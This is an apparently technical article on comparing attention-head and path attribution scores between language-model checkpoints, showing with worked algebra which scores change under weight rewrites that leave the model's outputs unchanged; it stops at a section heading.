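# Comparing attention-head and path attribution scores between model checkpoints

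## How heads and paths are scored, and what a comparison between checkpoints assumes

Researchers use attribution scores to express how much each part of a neural network contributes to an output. In language models the parts are mostly attention heads, which move information from one word position to another, and the paths along which one head's output reaches another head. The scores are used in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's internals what algorithm it runs. Developers save many checkpoints of a model (full sets of weights from different moments in pretraining, or from before and after fine-tuning), so a researcher can score the same heads in two checkpoints and compare the results. Whether a change in a head's score means that the head itself changed depends on how the score works.

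### The residual stream and the component sum

A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector and adds its output to it. An attention layer, made up of several heads, usually comes first, followed by an MLP layer, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately.

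Attention is usually described as stacking the outputs of a layer's heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head, which turns the product into a sum with a separate term for each head. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model commonly studied in this field, has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 144 such terms at each position.

At the top, a normalization layer divides the final residual stream $r$ by its own size. The unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, then turns the result into logits, one raw score per token, and a softmax function converts these into probabilities. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write this out for RMSNorm, the simpler of the two common normalization layers. Let $C_i$ be the vector that component $i$ added, $u_t$ the unembedding row of token $t$, $g$ the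 layer's learned gains and $D$ the length of the vectors. The logit of token $t$ is then

$$\ell_t=\frac{u_t\cdot(g\odot r)}{\sigma(r)}=\sum_i\frac{u_t\cdot(g\odot C_i)}{\sigma(r)},\qquad \sigma(r)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\textstyle\sum_j r_j^2}.$$

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the vector's mean and adds a learned bias. The subtraction can be applied to each term of the sum separately, and the bias adds one constant.

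This sum is exact on any given input, but $\sigma(r)$ in the denominator depends on all the components, so each head's term depends partly on the others. Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out because it merges into the neighboring weights "up to a variable scaling". That is often a reasonable simplification within one model, but the scaling may differ between checkpoints.

### The standard prompt and the metric

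*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification, the task on which researchers still try out most of these methods. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next token is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues traced the behavior in GPT-2 small to 26 heads. In the last step, heads they named "name mover heads" attend from the end of the prompt to "Mary" and copy it into the output.

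Most scores need a second, corrupted prompt that matches the clean one except in the detail that decides the answer, and there are several ways to make one:

- Wang and colleagues put in three unrelated names, which removes the answer altogether.
- Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, change the second "John" to "Mary", so that "John" becomes the right answer.
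- Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, change it to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that patching finds only the components that deal with the difference between the original and corrupted prompts. Comparing checkpoints therefore requires using the same corruption for each.

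The comparison also has to use the same metric, the single number that the researcher reads from the output. For this task, that is usually the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Across 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, ranked "Mary" above "John" 99.3% of the time, and gave "Mary" a mean probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, probably because it compares "Mary" with other words as well as "John".

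Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither the logit difference nor the probabilities, and the logit difference is linear in the residual stream apart from normalization. Probability is less reliable because a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Fine-tuning often shifts that starting probability, so a probability-based score can change even though the component still adds 2. The log-probability of the right answer has a milder version of this problem, since it levels off once that answer is much more likely than the others.

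### Four scores

**Direct logit attribution (DLA)** takes a head's term straight from the component sum. With the readout direction $w=u_{\text{Mary}}-u_{\text{John}}$,

$$\mathrm{DLA}_h=\frac{w\cdot(g\odot C_h)}{\sigma(r)},$$

where $\sigma(r)$ keeps its value from the ordinary forward pass (one run of the model from input to output). A single forward pass gives the DLA of every head. As bookkeeping DLA is exact, but it is no intervention, since nobody has taken the head away to see what happens. Taking it away at the last step gives the direct effect, $M(r)-M(r-C_h)$, where $M$ is the metric and the normalization layer recomputes its scale for the reduced vector.

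Papers use different names for DLA, and sometimes they compute different quantities. Rushing and Nanda (2024) call DLA the "direct effect" in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. The formula in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) applies LayerNorm to the head's output alone, which divides the output by its own size and so discards how strongly the head wrote. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) replaces the derivative of the normalization layer with the identity, so its score has no scale factor. Published scores for the same kind of head may therefore be in different units.

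**Activation patching** is an intervention. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt $x$, overwrites the output of head $h$ with its value on the corrupted prompt $x'$, and lets everything downstream recompute. In the notation of Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, where "do" marks the overwriting,

$$\mathrm{AP}_h=M\big(x\mid \mathrm{do}(h\leftarrow h(x'))\big)-M(x).$$

A head that supports "Mary" has a positive DLA but a negative score here, because corrupting it lowers the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda instead patch clean activations into the corrupted run. They divide the resulting change in logit difference by the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences, so a score of 1 means the patch fully recovers the clean logit difference.

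Corrupting a head and restoring it can give different scores. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two heads, either of which is enough for the right answer. Corrupting one of them changes nothing, but restoring one when both are corrupted brings the answer back. So if fine-tuning adds a redundant second head, the old head's score under corruption can fall sharply even though that head works as before.

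Activation patching also captures how later components respond. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head with a DLA of 0.5 whose replacement lowers the logit by only 0.2, because later components make up the difference. Patching requires one forward pass per component per prompt pair, which is manageable for 144 heads but impractical for single neurons. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons across all positions of a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

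**Path patching** narrows the intervention to one route, from a sender head $h$ to a receiver $R$. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head (the first two decide where that head attends, the third what it copies), or the end of the residual stream. The score is

$$\mathrm{PP}_{h\to R}=M\big(x\mid \mathrm{do}(R\leftarrow \tilde R_h)\big)-M(x),$$

and the work lies in computing $\tilde R_h$. The procedure of Wang and colleagues takes four forward passes:

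1. Run the corrupted prompt and store all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt and store all activations.
3. Run the clean prompt with $h$ at its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean value. Save the value that the receiver would have taken, which is $\tilde R_h$.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with only the receiver overwritten, and read the metric.

The third pass recomputes the MLP and normalization layers, so Wang and colleagues' measure of a head's "direct" effect on the logits includes the head's effect through later MLP layers, which DLA leaves out. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to any set of paths by expanding the network into a tree in which each path has its own copy of the input.

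**Attribution patching** replaces all these runs with a first-order estimate. It multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the metric responds to small changes in that activation:

$$\mathrm{AtP}_h=\big(h(x')-h(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial h}.$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass (the computation that yields gradients) score every component at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply the same idea to connections and call it edge attribution patching (EAP). For the edge from component $a$ to component $b$, the score is the change in $a$'s output times the gradient at $b$'s input. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, so a method that scores them all at once is appealing. Their graph treats MLP layers as separate components, so an edge from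 a head to the output excludes the indirect paths through MLP layers that Wang and colleagues' path patching includes.

The estimate can be badly wrong where the metric responds in a curve, or where saturation has flattened the gradient to almost zero. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG, therefore averages the gradient over $K$ points on the straight line between the two prompts' input embeddings $e'$ and $e$:

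$$\mathrm{EAP\text{-}IG}_{a\to b}=(z'_a-z_a)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_b M\!\left(e'+\tfrac{k}{K}(e-e')\right),$$

where $z_a$ and $z'_a$ are $a$'s clean and corrupted outputs. They settle on $K=5$. Here too a name can cover different quantities. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) writes plain EAP as activation times gradient, with no corrupted prompt in the formula.

| Score | Status | Cost per prompt pair |
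|---|---|---|
| DLA | exact term of a sum, no intervention | 1 forward pass for all heads, no corrupted prompt |
| Activation patching | exact intervention | 2 forward passes, plus 1 per component |
| Path patching | exact intervention on the chosen route | 2 forward passes, plus 2 per route |
| Attribution patching, EAP | first-order approximation | 2 forward and 1 backward pass for everything |
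| EAP-IG | approximation with averaged gradients | roughly $K$ times EAP |

"Exact" in the table means that the score equals the effect of the stated intervention in that one model.

### What researchers want from a comparison

Training can improve a model at a task by building a new mechanism, strengthening an existing one, or leaving the mechanism alone and changing something around it. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied this question by testing Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it on recalling which object is in which box. Llama-7B got 66% right, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%. Prakash and colleagues asked whether the fine-tuned models used the same heads, whether those heads had the same roles, and which step had improved. They concluded that fine-tuning had mostly strengthened an existing mechanism.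 Researchers are still studying where fine-tuned behaviors arise, including in *KV-Cache Patching* (2026).

Comparing scores between checkpoints can suggest that training built something new (heads that scored near zero now score high), strengthened existing heads (the same heads score higher), or left them unchanged (the scores stay the same). All three inferences assume that a unit of score means the same thing in both checkpoints, which the formulas don't guarantee. Of the four quantities in the DLA formula, only $C_h$ comes from the head. The readout direction $w$ and the gains $g$ are weights elsewhere in the model, and $\sigma(r)$ depends on what every component wrote. A patching score depends on every later layer, and training may have altered any of them.

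Prakash and colleagues used path patching to identify a list of heads, scoring each by the relative change in the probability of the right answer. To establish what those heads did, they used a masking method that tests which kind of information a component carries, and they also patched activations from the fine-tuned models into the original. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares models trained on different languages, acknowledges that path patching by itself "only identifies important heads".

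### Three meanings of "the function did not change"

A claim that training preserved a function can mean any of the following.

The two checkpoints have the *same output distribution*, meaning that they give every token the same probability on every input. Their logits may still differ by a constant added to every token's logit, because the softmax cancels it.

*Same ranking of tokens.* On every input, both checkpoints put the tokens in the same order of likelihood. If both always pick the most likely token, they write the same text, though they may assign it different probabilities.

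A head does the *same work* in two checkpoints if, on the same inputs, it attends to the same tokens and writes the same information into the residual stream.

If two checkpoints have the same output distribution, they also rank the possible outputs the same way, but checkpoints with the same ranking can have different distributions. Neither kind of match shows that an individual head does the same thing in both checkpoints, because other heads can take over its function without changing the output. The output can also change while a head stays the same, because other parts of the model can change.

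Now suppose a name mover's DLA on the Mary-and-John prompt rises from 2.0 to 3.0 between two checkpoints. At least four histories fit:

| What training did | Output distribution | Ranking | The head's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved part of a neighboring head's output into this head, leaving the layer's total the same on every input | same | same | changed |
| Multiplied every logit by 1.5 through the final normalization layer | sharper | same | same |
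| Made later components write less, so that $\sigma(r)$ fell by a third | can change | can change | same |
| Raised the head's attention to "Mary" from 0.4 to 0.6 | changes | can change | same job, done more strongly |

The last row assumes that the head's entire effect in favor of "Mary" comes from that token and that $\sigma(r)$ barely changes. Only this row fits what people ordinarily mean by a strengthened mechanism. The first row shows one of many ways to rewrite the weights that change the scores but keep the model's outputs exactly the same.

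Patching scores have the same ambiguity. Multiplying every logit by 1.5 also multiplies every activation, path and attribution patching effect on the logit difference by 1.5. GPT-2 small's average logit difference would rise from 3.56 to 5.34. At that average, the probability of "Mary", counting only the two names, would rise from about 97% to 99.5%, and every head would appear 1.5 times as important.

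Wang and colleagues used two other measurements to identify what the name movers do. They recorded where the heads attend and found that, on average, 0.59 of their attention goes to the right name. They also passed name tokens through each head's weights and checked whether the same name was among the top five predictions. It was more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Repeating the attention measurement at the second checkpoint would distinguish raised attention from a smaller $\sigma(r)$, which the DLA cannot do because it is 3.0 in both cases.

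## Algebraic evidence: weight changes that leave outputs the same but move the scores

A function-preserving rewrite changes a model's weights but leaves its output distribution the same on every input. Transformers allow many such rewrites, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known ones. Each can be used to test attribution scores by rewriting a checkpoint and scoring the heads in both copies. Because the copies behave identically, any difference between their scores comes from how the weights represent the function. If training can shift the weights in the same direction as a rewrite, a comparison of checkpoints will pick up that shift too.

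The idea is older than the study of attention heads. In 2017, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks with the same outputs on all inputs should get the same attributions. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) discusses this requirement alongside two related findings. Kindermans and colleagues showed that a constant shift of the input can change some saliency maps (pictures of which pixels influenced an answer) without changing the network's output. Dinh and colleagues (2017) showed that measures of how flat the loss is around a trained network, which people had used to explain why networks generalize, depend on how the network is parameterized.

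Implementation invariance concerns attributions to inputs, which the two networks share. It doesn't carry over directly to attributions to heads, because two arbitrary networks may not have matching heads. A rewrite of one network's weights does specify which head in the new copy corresponds to which head in the old one, so their scores can be compared.

### A model with two heads

The effects are easiest to see in a model small enough to compute by hand. Its residual stream has two coordinates, and its normalization layer divides the stream vector by its length, with all gains equal to 1. Head A writes $(3,0)$ and head B writes $(0,4)$. The vocabulary has two tokens, "Mary" with unembedding row $(1,0)$ and "John" with unembedding row $(0,1)$.

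The stream is then $(3,4)$, which has length 5, so the logits are 0.6 and 0.8. The logit difference is $-0.2$ and the probability of "Mary" is 0.45. On the corrupted prompt, let each head write the opposite of what it writes here, $(-3,0)$ and $(0,-4)$. With the logit difference as the metric, the scores are:

| Score | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| DLA | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Direct effect | 0.8 | −1.2 |
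| Activation patching | −1.2 | 1.6 |
| Attribution patching | −1.34 | 1.34 |

Only the normalization layer and the unembedding come after these heads, so the direct effect equals the effect of zero ablation (overwriting a head's output with zeros) with the sign reversed. It differs from DLA because DLA holds the normalization scale fixed. Attribution patching takes the dot product of the metric's gradient at the clean stream, $(0.224,-0.168)$, and the change in head A's output, $(-6,0)$, which gives $-1.344$. The exact answer is $-1.2$. The estimate is off because flipping a head's whole output is a large step for a linear approximation.

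### Scaling everything written to the residual stream

If we multiply the embeddings, every head's output matrix, every MLP layer's output matrix and the biases that go with them by the same number $k$, the residual stream becomes $k$ times as large everywhere. Every component reads the stream through a normalization layer, which divides out $k$, so its input doesn't change.

In real models this rewrite is very slightly inexact, because normalization layers add a small constant inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero. Multiplying that constant by $k^2$ makes the rewrite exact. Kim leaves such rewrites out of the audit described below because of this inexactness and for similar reasons.

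DLA doesn't move, provided that it includes the normalization scale:

$$\frac{w\cdot(g\odot kC_h)}{\sigma(kr)}=\frac{k\,w\cdot(g\odot C_h)}{k\,\sigma(r)}=\mathrm{DLA}_h.$$

With $k=2$, the heads write $(6,0)$ and $(0,8)$, the stream has length 10, and the scores are still 0.6 and $-0.8$. Without division by that length, the scores would have gone from 3 and $-4$ to 6 and $-8$. The score in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* has no scale factor, so it changes with $k$ in this way.

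Activation and path patching don't move either, since the patched stream is also $k$ times as large and the normalization layer again removes the factor. Attribution patching takes one more step. The new metric at $kr$ equals the old metric at $r$, so by the chain rule the gradient is $1/k$ times its old value, while the change in activation is $k$ times its old value:

$$k\big(h(x')-h(x)\big)^{\top}\cdot\frac{1}{k}\frac{\partial M}{\partial h}=\mathrm{AtP}_h.$$

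For head A, $-6\times0.224$ becomes $-12\times0.112$, and both equal $-1.344$. EAP and EAP-IG scores are also unchanged, for the same reason. A researcher who reported only gradient size would wrongly conclude that every head had become half as important.

Patching *between* checkpoints loses this protection. Prakash and colleagues, for instance, moved activations from fine-tuned models into the original. If someone puts head A's output from the doubled copy into the original model, the stream becomes $(6,4)$ and the logit difference goes from $-0.2$ to $+0.28$, even though the two versions of the head differ only in the scale of their output.

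There is reason to expect some drift of this kind in training. If scaling all these weights together leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so a plain gradient step slightly increases their overall norm. Weight decay, a common training penalty, shrinks them. The balance between the two can change the size of the stream without affecting predictions.

### Moving scale between the final gain and the unembedding

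The logits depend on the final gain $g_j$ of coordinate $j$ and the unembedding entry $U_{tj}$ for token $t$ only through their product $U_{tj}\,g_j$. Halving a gain and doubling the matching column of the unembedding therefore leaves the logits unchanged, and the scaling factor can differ for each coordinate.

DLA as defined here contains both factors and stays the same. Patching scores and attribution patching also stay the same, since the heads come before both factors and the map from stream to logits hasn't changed. But the scores can change if a researcher projects head outputs directly onto the unembedding and omits the gain. Suppose the gains in the example change from $(1,1)$ to $(0.5,2)$, so that the unembedding rows become $(2,0)$ and $(0,0.5)$. DLA with the gain is still 0.6 and $-0.8$. Without it, the scores are 1.2 and $-0.4$, and head A appears to be the stronger of the two.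 The order changes because each coordinate has its own factor, whereas a single overall factor would have preserved it.

GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so for that model the rewrite needs a separate copy of the unembedding. Otherwise the rewrite would change the first layer's input.

### Adding one vector to every unembedding row

Add the same vector $v$ to every row of the unembedding. Each logit rises by the same amount:

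$$\ell_t\;\to\;\ell_t+\frac{v\cdot(g\odot r)}{\sigma(r)}.$$

The extra term varies between prompts but is the same for every token, so the softmax cancels it. Zhao and colleagues list this as the translation symmetry of the softmax. The readout direction $w$ is the difference of two rows, so $v$ cancels in every score based on a logit difference. It also cancels in scores based on probability, log-probability or loss.

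Scores based on a single logit do change. Head $h$'s DLA on any one token rises by $v\cdot(g\odot C_h)/\sigma(r)$, which can have either sign and any size. In the example, with $v=(0,1)$, the rows become $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$ and the logits become 1.4 and 1.6, still 0.2 apart. Head B's contribution to the logit of "Mary" rises from 0 to 0.8. A researcher comparing the two copies would report that head B had learned to promote "Mary", although both copies make identical predictions.

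Activation patching scores, which use exact interventions, also differ between the two copies. When the original copy runs with head B at its corrupted value, the logit of "Mary" stays at 0.6, so B's activation patching score on that logit is 0. In the new copy, the same intervention changes the logit from 1.4 to $-0.2$, a score of $-1.6$. The attribution patching score on the same logit is 0.77 in the original copy and 0.19 in the new one. Neither is a good estimate, again because the step is so large. The interventions are sound, but the quantity they measure has no fixed meaning, because a single logit includes an amount that doesn't affect the model's output.

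How much $v$ drifts in training depends on the optimizer. For next-token prediction, the gradient on token $t$'s row is the normalized stream multiplied by $p_t - 1$ if $t$ is the correct token and by $p_t$ otherwise, where $p_t$ is the predicted probability of $t$. These gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent leaves the average row unchanged. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales each entry separately, so the updates no longer cancel. Weight decay shrinks the average row directly. If the model shares its unembedding with its embedding, gradients from the input side also move the average.

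### Moving a constant out of a head

In GPT-2 and some other models each head has a value bias $b_V$, a fixed vector that the head adds to whatever it copies. Let $a_j$ be the attention to position $j$ and $x_j$ the normalized stream there. The head writes

$$C_h=\sum_j a_j\,(x_jW_V+b_V)\,W_O=\sum_j a_j\,x_jW_VW_O+b_VW_O,$$

where the last step uses the fact that attention weights sum to 1. The head therefore adds $b_VW_O$ on every prompt, wherever it attends. The attention layer has an output bias that does the same job, so one can delete the constant from the head and add it to the layer's bias. The layer's total output doesn't change. This is exact only where the model has such biases, or where one is willing to add them; the Llama models have none in their attention layers.

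Suppose that $(0,1)$ of the $(0,4)$ that head B writes is a constant of this kind. After the constant is moved to the layer's bias, B writes $(0,3)$ and its DLA goes from $-0.8$ to $-0.6$, with the other $-0.2$ now attributed to the bias. B's direct effect also changes, from $-1.2$ to $-0.83$, because removing the head no longer removes the constant. One could instead add $(0,-4)$ to head B's constant and $(0,4)$ to the layer's bias, after which B would write nothing on this prompt and have a DLA of zero. The same can be done with any constant that the head's output matrix can produce, so there is no limit to how far the score can move.

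Scores that compare a clean and a corrupted prompt do not change, because the constant is the same on both prompts and cancels. Before the $(0,1)$ moved to the layer's bias, patching changed head B's output from $(0,4)$ to $(0,-4)$; afterwards, it changes the output from $(0,3)$ to $(0,-5)$. Once the bias is added, the patched stream is $(3,-4)$ and the score is 1.6 in both cases. Attribution patching scores do not change either, because they use the same difference and the same gradient. Scores from the version of EAP in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* do change, because it multiplies activation by gradient without a corrupted prompt, so nothing cancels the constant.

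Head B does write something different after the move, so its DLA score should change if the score is only meant to record what each head writes. But the part that moved doesn't depend on the prompt or on the head's attention, and it could just as well belong to any other head in the layer. A score that includes it is therefore partly arbitrary as a measure of what a head does with its input.

### Rescaling inside a head

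A head decides where to attend by taking dot products of queries and keys. Doubling its queries and halving its keys leaves every dot product the same. What the head copies depends in the same way on its value matrix and output matrix, so doubling one and halving the other leaves its output the same:

$$(cq)\cdot(k/c)=q\cdot k,\qquad (c\,W_V)(W_O/c)=W_VW_O.$$

For a standard head, $c$ can be any invertible matrix, with its inverse applied on the other side (transposed for the keys). In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, van Nierop (2024) derives these rewrites together with a shared rotation of the whole residual stream, and counts 1,473,409 redundant parameters in GPT-2, or 1.3% of the model. Most of these (1,179,648) come from the 144 heads, each of which has two free $64\times64$ matrices. Some newer designs use rotary position embeddings, which encode word order by rotating queries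 and keys. These rule out most of the matrices for the query–key pair but still allow plain rescaling.

Scores for a whole head can't change here, because the head's output $C_h$ is the same vector as before. Rescaling also doesn't change attribution patching scores computed further inside the head, at the queries or the mixed values. Suppose head A produces its $(3,0)$ by multiplying a mixed value of 3 by output weights $(1,0)$. On the corrupted prompt the mixed value is $-3$, so the change is $-6$, the gradient is 0.224 and the score is $-1.344$. If the value matrix doubles and the output weights halve, the change is $-12$ and the gradient is 0.112, so the score is still $-1.344$.

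The gradients on the *weights* behave differently. The gradient on a head's output weights is the mixed value times the gradient on the stream, which has length 0.28. This gives 0.84 for head A and 1.12 for head B, whose mixed value is 4. After A's value matrix doubles, head A's figure rises to 1.68 and it ranks first, although neither head's output has changed.

Scores for single coordinates are less stable than scores for whole heads. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, reorders the coordinates of the residual stream and flips some of their signs, adjusting all weights to match. The model still computes the same function, but none of the ten top-ranked coordinates from before the change are in the top ten afterward. Undoing the reordering is enough to recover gradient-times-activation scores, because the sign flips in the gradient and the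 activation cancel. A head's total over all coordinates doesn't change at all. Sweeney found that models descended from the same base kept 96.2% to 100% of coordinates in their original places, so this is mostly a theoretical worry for fine-tuning. It matters far more for two models trained from scratch.

### Multiplying the unembedding

Multiplying every entry of the unembedding by a positive number $a$ keeps the ranking of tokens the same on every input, but it makes the probabilities sharper if $a>1$ and flatter if $a<1$, so it isn't strictly function-preserving.

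Scores based on logits or logit differences scale with $a$. For $a=2$, the DLA values in the example become 1.2 and $-1.6$, and the activation patching scores become $-2.4$ and 3.2. The ratio between heads stays the same, so dividing the scores by some total can cancel $a$.

Scores based on probability don't even preserve the ratio between two heads' effects. In the original model, patching head A lowers the probability of "Mary" from 0.45 to 0.20, and patching head B raises it to 0.80, so A's effect is 72% as large as B's. With $a=10$, the probability starts at 0.12, so patching A can lower it by at most 0.12, while patching B raises it almost to 1. A's effect is now 14% as large as B's, although neither head has changed.

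Real models can produce the same effect without changing the unembedding. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes "entropy neurons" in GPT-2 models, which write in directions that the unembedding maps to zero. They add nothing directly to any logit, but they make the stream longer, so the final normalization layer shrinks all the logits together. If the stream in the example had a third coordinate that both unembedding rows multiply by zero, and a neuron wrote 12 there, the stream's length would rise from 5 to 13 and the DLA values would shrink to 0.23 and $-0.31$. This has the same effect as $a=5/13$, except that the scaling can vary from prompt to prompt. The same entropy neurons appeared in the original GPT-2 models, in fine-tuned versions and in versions without normalization layers.

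### The rewrites side by side

The table shows the results. The metric is the logit difference in every column except the single-logit column and the last column. "Weight-gradient norm" means the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to a head's own weights.

| Rewrite | DLA | Zero ablation, direct effect | Activation and path patching | Attribution patching, EAP, EAP-IG | Same scores on a single logit | Weight-gradient norm |
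|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream times $k$ | same (times $k$ if the normalization scale is left out) | same | same | same | same | changes |
| Scale moved between final gain and unembedding | same (changes if the gain is left out) | same | same | same | same | same |
| One vector added to every unembedding row | same | same | same | same | **all change** | same |
| Constant moved from value bias to output bias | **changes** | **changes** | same | same | as for the logit difference | changes |
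| Query up and key down, or value up and output down | same | same | same | same | same | **changes** |
| Unembedding times $a$ (keeps only the ranking) | times $a$ | times $a$ | times $a$ | times $a$ | times $a$ | changes |

Scores from patching between a clean and a corrupted prompt, measured as a logit difference, stay the same under every rewrite that preserves the output distribution. The gradient estimates also stay the same, though they may be inaccurate. All six rewrites leave every head's attention pattern unchanged, which is a reason to record attention patterns alongside the scores.

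### An audit of gradient rankings

Kim ran the test on trained models by rescaling weights within each head. In a copy of each model, Kim multiplied the queries of each head in a layer by a different factor, from 0.125 to 10, and the keys by its inverse, or did the same with the values and output matrix. After checking that the original and the copy gave the same logits, Kim computed gradients in both, ranked the heads by the norm of the gradient on their weights, and compared the rankings and any decisions based on them.

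The main experiment consisted of 66 such audits, each on one layer of a text classifier (DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa or ELECTRA) fine-tuned for a task from GLUE, a standard set of English language tests. No prediction changed, and the largest difference in any logit was 0.000015. But at this strength of rescaling, the two copies shared a median of one of their top three heads, the same as for two random picks of three from the 12 heads in each layer.

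When Kim instead ranked heads by how much removing each one changed the output, the two copies had the same top three in all 66 audits. This follows from the algebra, because removing a head takes away the same contribution in either copy. The result therefore mainly confirms that the comparison was set up correctly.

A theorem in the same paper shows how bad things can get. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the squared gradient norms on the two matrices of a pair. After rescaling by $c$, the head's combined score is

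$$S(c)=\sqrt{\alpha c^2+\beta/c^2}.$$

If neither gradient is zero, this has a minimum of $\sqrt{2\sqrt{\alpha\beta}}$ and no maximum. We can therefore choose target scores for the heads in a layer, in any order, as long as they are all above the highest of the heads' minimums. Each head has a scale factor that reaches its target, and scaling one head doesn't change the others' scores, so any ranking is possible without changing the model's function. Kim did this on a layer of DistilBERT and exactly reversed the ranking of its 12 heads, using factors between 0.159 and 4.53.

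Rescaling a model's queries and keys can change the result of pruning, which removes heads that seem unimportant to make the model smaller. An ELECTRA model classified the sentiment of film-review sentences with 95.18% accuracy. Kim removed the 22 of its 144 heads with the smallest gradients, once in the original copy and once in a rescaled copy. The two lists of removed heads had 18 in common. The list from the original copy included every head in the last layer, and accuracy fell to 50.92%, about the level of guessing. The list from the rescaled copy left out two of those heads, and accuracy stayed at 94.84%. The original weights gave the worse list, so there's no reason to trust the original scaling more.

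This audit tests the norms of parameter gradients, not DLA, activation patching or attribution patching, so its results don't count against those methods. Kim notes that products of activation and gradient avoid the failure because the two factors scale in opposite directions. The same is true of products of weight and gradient. This weight change therefore can't alter a ranking of heads by such a product, but it could alter a comparison of raw gradient norms across checkpoints.

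Ordinary fine-tuning probably does not produce shifts this large. In the eight public checkpoints that Kim measured, the norms of a head's query and key weights never differed by more than a factor of 1.19, and those of its value and output weights never by more than 1.43. During three epochs of fine-tuning DistilBERT, accuracy rose from 50.92% to 90.48%, while the summary figures for this imbalance stayed the same to three decimal places. With factors between 0.5 and 2, which are much closer to what occurs naturally but still larger, DistilBERT's mean top-three overlap was 0.79.

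Deliberate rescaling is the bigger risk. Some methods of quantization (storing weights at lower precision) rescale paired matrices so that they round better, and this can happen between saving one checkpoint and scoring the next. Even mild factors can matter. In a RoBERTa model for detecting paraphrases, value–output factors between 0.5 and 2 changed which heads a pruning rule removed and changed accuracy by 17.89 percentage points.

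### Fixing the free choices

Researchers can put both checkpoints into one standard form before scoring them, instead of looking for a score that no rewrite changes. Many interpretability researchers already do this because TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying language models, does it by default when processing weights. The documentation of its `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module describes the steps, which correspond closely to the rewrites above.

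The library folds each normalization layer's gain into the weight matrix that follows by multiplying the two, and it moves the layer's bias into the following bias. The unembedding then contains the final gain, so nobody can leave it out by mistake.

*Centering the unembedding.* The library subtracts the average row from every row. In the example, the average is $(0.5,0.5)$ and the centered rows are $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(-0.5,0.5)$. The rewritten copy, with rows $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$, has the average $(0.5,1.5)$ and the same centered rows. Centering changes head B's DLA on "Mary" from 0 in one copy and 0.8 in the other to $-0.4$ in both.

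Folding the value biases moves each head's constant contribution into the layer's output bias. The reason given in TransformerLens is that it doesn't matter which head such a bias belongs to. Folding also affects some models that originally have no value biases, such as GPT-Neo, because folding the bias of the preceding LayerNorm creates value biases, which then move into the output bias.

For models with LayerNorm, the library also centers everything that writes to the residual stream. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so adding the same number to every coordinate of a head's output has no effect on the model, but it changes the length of the head's output and any score that uses the raw length. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so the library must skip this step for models that use it.

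A further step, experimental and off by default, standardizes the split between queries and keys and between values and outputs. It rebuilds each pair from a singular value decomposition of their product, which breaks a matrix into perpendicular directions with a strength for each. Kim's simpler remedy is to rescale each pair until its two matrices have equal norms. After that, both copies of the ELECTRA model lost the same 22 heads. The shared list can still be a bad one, because a score that doesn't depend on how the weights are written may still be a poor guide to importance.

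After centering, a single-logit score measures how much a head raises "Mary" relative to the average of all tokens, so it depends on the rows of tokens unrelated to the task. If fine-tuning changes many of those rows between checkpoints, or the developer adds tokens to mark conversation turns, the average shifts and so does every single-logit score. The logit difference between two named tokens does not depend on this average. The DLA function in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) accepts either one token or a pair, and only the pair gives the logit difference.

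Two of the six changes remain possible after this processing. The overall size of the residual stream can still vary, but this does not distort a DLA that includes the normalization scale. The other is the multiplied unembedding, which no standard form can remove without altering the model's probabilities. The two checkpoints also need the same settings, because the user can turn off each processing step. Loading one with folded value biases and the other without would change the DLA of every head that has such a bias, even if the two files held identical weights.

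## Controlled tests of direct logit attribution with and without normalization layers

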